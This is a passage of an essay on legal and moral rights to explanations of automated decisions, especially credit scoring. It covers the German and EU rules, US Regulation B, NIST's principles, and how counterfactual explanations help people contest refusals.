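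Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that the right arises only after someone has lost a loan or a flat. People who merely want to know how SCHUFA rates them have no claim to the details. For example, SCHUFA says it calculates its "base score" only for the person's own information and never sends it to companies. If that is true, the person has no GDPR right to learn how SCHUFA calculated it. The objection is strong, because someone who finds a mistake before applying for a flat may still get the flat.

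### New German rules for scores

A month after the rulings, a new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, came into force. It goes further towards justification than the GDPR does. The text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by a committee of the German parliament. Anyone who produces a score under this provision must, on request, tell the person in clear and simple language:

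- which of the person's data and which criteria went into the score
- how the most influential criteria weigh against one another
- the *Aussagekraft* of this particular score
- what scores the company has produced and who received them.

The second and third items contain the same expressions that the federal court found too vague in the Dresden order. Courts will now have to define them. For a 22 per cent probability, an account of the *Aussagekraft* might include how many people with similar scores paid and how uncertain the estimate is for someone with few records. These details would be evidence about whether the prediction is right, which a description of the calculation does not provide.

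The provision also bars a score from using a person's age, gender, name, address, social media data or the payments into and out of their bank accounts. Any other data must be shown, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the predicted behaviour. If the lender's network produced such a score from postcodes, a faithful explanation would reveal that the lender had broken the law. This gives the lender a strong motive to prefer the missed-payments surrogate, which makes it more important to check that the explanation is faithful.

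Section 37a applies directly only to automated decisions, according to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) from the Datenschutzkonferenz, the body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. This is because EU law lets member states make exceptions to the ban on such decisions but not write their own general rules for processing data. If a loan officer really makes the decision and the score is one consideration among several, the ban on using addresses has only an indirect effect, which is that a company relying on its legitimate interests to process the data should still take into account the value judgements behind the list of forbidden data.

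### Other laws and a US standard

Other rules divide the requirements differently. The table compares two EU laws, the US rule on credit refusals and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

| Rule | What the explanation must describe | How understandable it must be | Must it give grounds for the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18(8) | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing | Clear and comprehensible | No, but the consumer can ask the lender for a review |
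| EU AI Act (2024), Article 86 | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | Not expressly |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, from the factors the lender actually considered or scored | Specific, but not how or why a factor counted | No |
| NIST's four principles (2021) | The system's real reason or process | Understandable to its intended users | No |

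Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of the gap in the GDPR because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act as adopted, the article applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The article's phrase "the main elements of the decision" could be read to include a human decision-maker's reasons, which may differ in kind from anything in the model.

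The US rule separates faithfulness from justification most sharply. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of an applicant's car. If the car's age was a principal reason for refusing a loan, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. The lender need not explain the connection, but it may not substitute a better-sounding reason or tell the applicant only that their score was too low. Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat the duty as current law and argue that both its wording and its purposes require faithful reasons.

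NIST's voluntary guidance has separate principles for whether an explanation is understandable and whether it is accurate. Its first principle requires only that a system provide some evidence or reasons with its outputs, which a placebo explanation could do. The second, "meaningful", requires that the intended users can understand the explanation. The third, "explanation accuracy", requires that the explanation correctly reflect why the system produced the output, which NIST distinguishes from the accuracy of the decision itself. The fourth, "knowledge limits", requires that a system operate only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. This gives people some grounds for relying on the outputs they receive, though it does not provide a reason for any particular output.

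None of these rules specifies how to test whether an explanation is faithful, even though the usual metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and others, 2024) compares several areas of European law and concludes that each requires different properties of an explanation. It finds that existing methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially for correctness and for estimates of how certain an explanation is. Shanklin and colleagues cite work warning that ambiguity in explanations constructed after the fact lets companies choose ones that are hard to contest.

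Legislators could reduce this problem without choosing a metric by requiring the company to state what its explanation implies, for example that it would have approved the application if the applicant had not missed payments. The company would also have to let an auditor check this by running the model on the altered application. The CJEU's remark about varying the data suggests a similar approach.

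### Can people use an explanation to contest a decision?

An explanation that meets every legal requirement may still be of little use to someone who thinks the decision was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how far counterfactuals help. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which should lead to a review, and does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

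They contrast contesting a decision with recourse, which means helping someone get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the lender and the applicant are cooperating and that the first decision was acceptable. Someone who contests a decision assumes that it was not, and the lender may have an interest in hiding the mistake. The two purposes also usually need different counterfactuals. Advice about the future must be about things people can change, such as their savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination is typically about things they cannot, such as their race or age. The postcode could serve either purpose, because the refused applicants could move house or object to the lender's use of their address.

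Huang and Grote test counterfactuals on three kinds of error. Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. The counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result supports his complaint, if true. But he would also have to show that he scored badly because of his illness and that the illness did not matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

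Behm would also have to receive the right counterfactual. Many are true of any one decision, and "you would have got the job with a PhD" may be as true as the one about the test. A company can choose whichever suits it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. They propose that companies give the explanation that best helps the person understand why they got that decision. Huang and Grote reply that this is too narrow, because someone who would have been hired if they had been of another race and otherwise identical has grounds to complain even if race was not the main reason.

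Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might refuse an applicant who is a Black woman, and still refuse her if she were either white or a man, but accept her if she were both. Someone has to check every combination to rule this out. With *n* protected features and one alternative value for each, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

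The method has a more basic limit where the law already keeps protected features out of the model. A German credit score is not allowed to use gender, so a lawful model has no entry for gender to change. The model might still treat women worse because of another feature that differs between women and men. Huang and Grote mention that postcodes can stand in for race in segregated areas, but an applicant would have to know which feature was the stand-in before asking about it. Comparing outcomes across groups is a better way to find such a pattern, but it requires data on many applicants.

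In the second case, a hospital's model that is usually right wrongly predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he were not vegan. For most people, being vegan is a reasonable basis for the prediction, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But the reasoning does not apply to Yaojun because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron.

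Yaojun learns from the counterfactual that his diet made the difference, but not why diet matters. To object, he needs to know how diet affects iron and how iron affects anaemia, much as a doctor needs to know why tetracycline is bad for young children before deciding when to prescribe it anyway. Huang and Grote conclude that he needs medical knowledge that few patients have. A justification given with the counterfactual would supply some of it. Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the case for using a model at all, and they assign it to experts. But the grounds for a single output can be just as important to the person who wants to dispute it.

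In the third case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio and gave a threshold she could see she already met. Showing her the bank's data and asking whether they are correct would be simpler. The CJEU's requirement that people can understand which of their data a company used helps here, regardless of how good the rest of the explanation is.

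### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on a model, so that the company doesn't choose the explanation. Each of the 28 applicants with three or more missed payments could ask what the model would decide with a clean payment record, and then with a different address. The answers would show that the explanation was false and reveal the true reason.

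The number of questions must be limited because someone who could ask unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But applicants can then waste their questions, and most would not think to ask about their address. Huang and Grote therefore want caseworkers to help, as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might be causing a headache. A caseworker who had already seen several refusals from one postcode would know to ask about the address. This would cost much more than generating one counterfactual automatically, and they warn against treating counterfactuals alone as a cheap solution.

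A successful challenge does not always change the outcome, since a person who reviewed the 28 refusals might uphold them because of the missed payments. Section 37a gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, to state their view and to have a human decide, but it does not guarantee that the human will consider anything other than the score.

### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

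Laws vary between countries, so philosophers have asked whether people are owed an explanation whatever the law requires. Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that they are, because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how institutions make decisions about them so that they can look after their own interests, by planning ahead and by objecting when something has gone wrong. Behm's case is one of her examples. An applicant who does not know that a personality test decided the outcome cannot prepare for the test or complain about it.

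Huang and Grote summarise several objections to this argument. Some critics hold that self-advocacy alone does not establish a right. Taylor argues that the explanations available for AI may miss what made the difference to a decision. Grote, in earlier work with Paulo, argued that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret these explanations. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that the right exists, partly because it would hold algorithms to a higher standard of openness than people expect of other institutions.

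This last objection is weaker for lending than it may be elsewhere. Regulation B already holds lenders in the United States to the same standard whether a loan officer or a scoring system refused the applicant, and requires the reasons to be specific and accurate. A lender can easily check the reasons given for a model's decision by rerunning the model with one entry changed. It seems odd to excuse the lender from this check because nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain in the same way.

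The objection about knowledge is more serious, and the studies of placebo explanations support it. If people cannot tell a good explanation from an empty one, a right to explanations may reassure them without protecting them. Some critics would rely on public bodies instead. Taylor proposes assessing the effects of AI systems on society, while Grote and Paulo want independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines.

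Huang and Grote object that these alternatives leave individuals with no part to play. Keeping both also helps to catch different problems. An auditor with access to the bank's model and records could discover its use of postcodes far more easily than 30 refused applicants who have never met. But the auditor would have no reason to suspect that the bank had recorded Aisha's debts wrongly, while Aisha could find the mistake in a minute if the bank showed her the figures.
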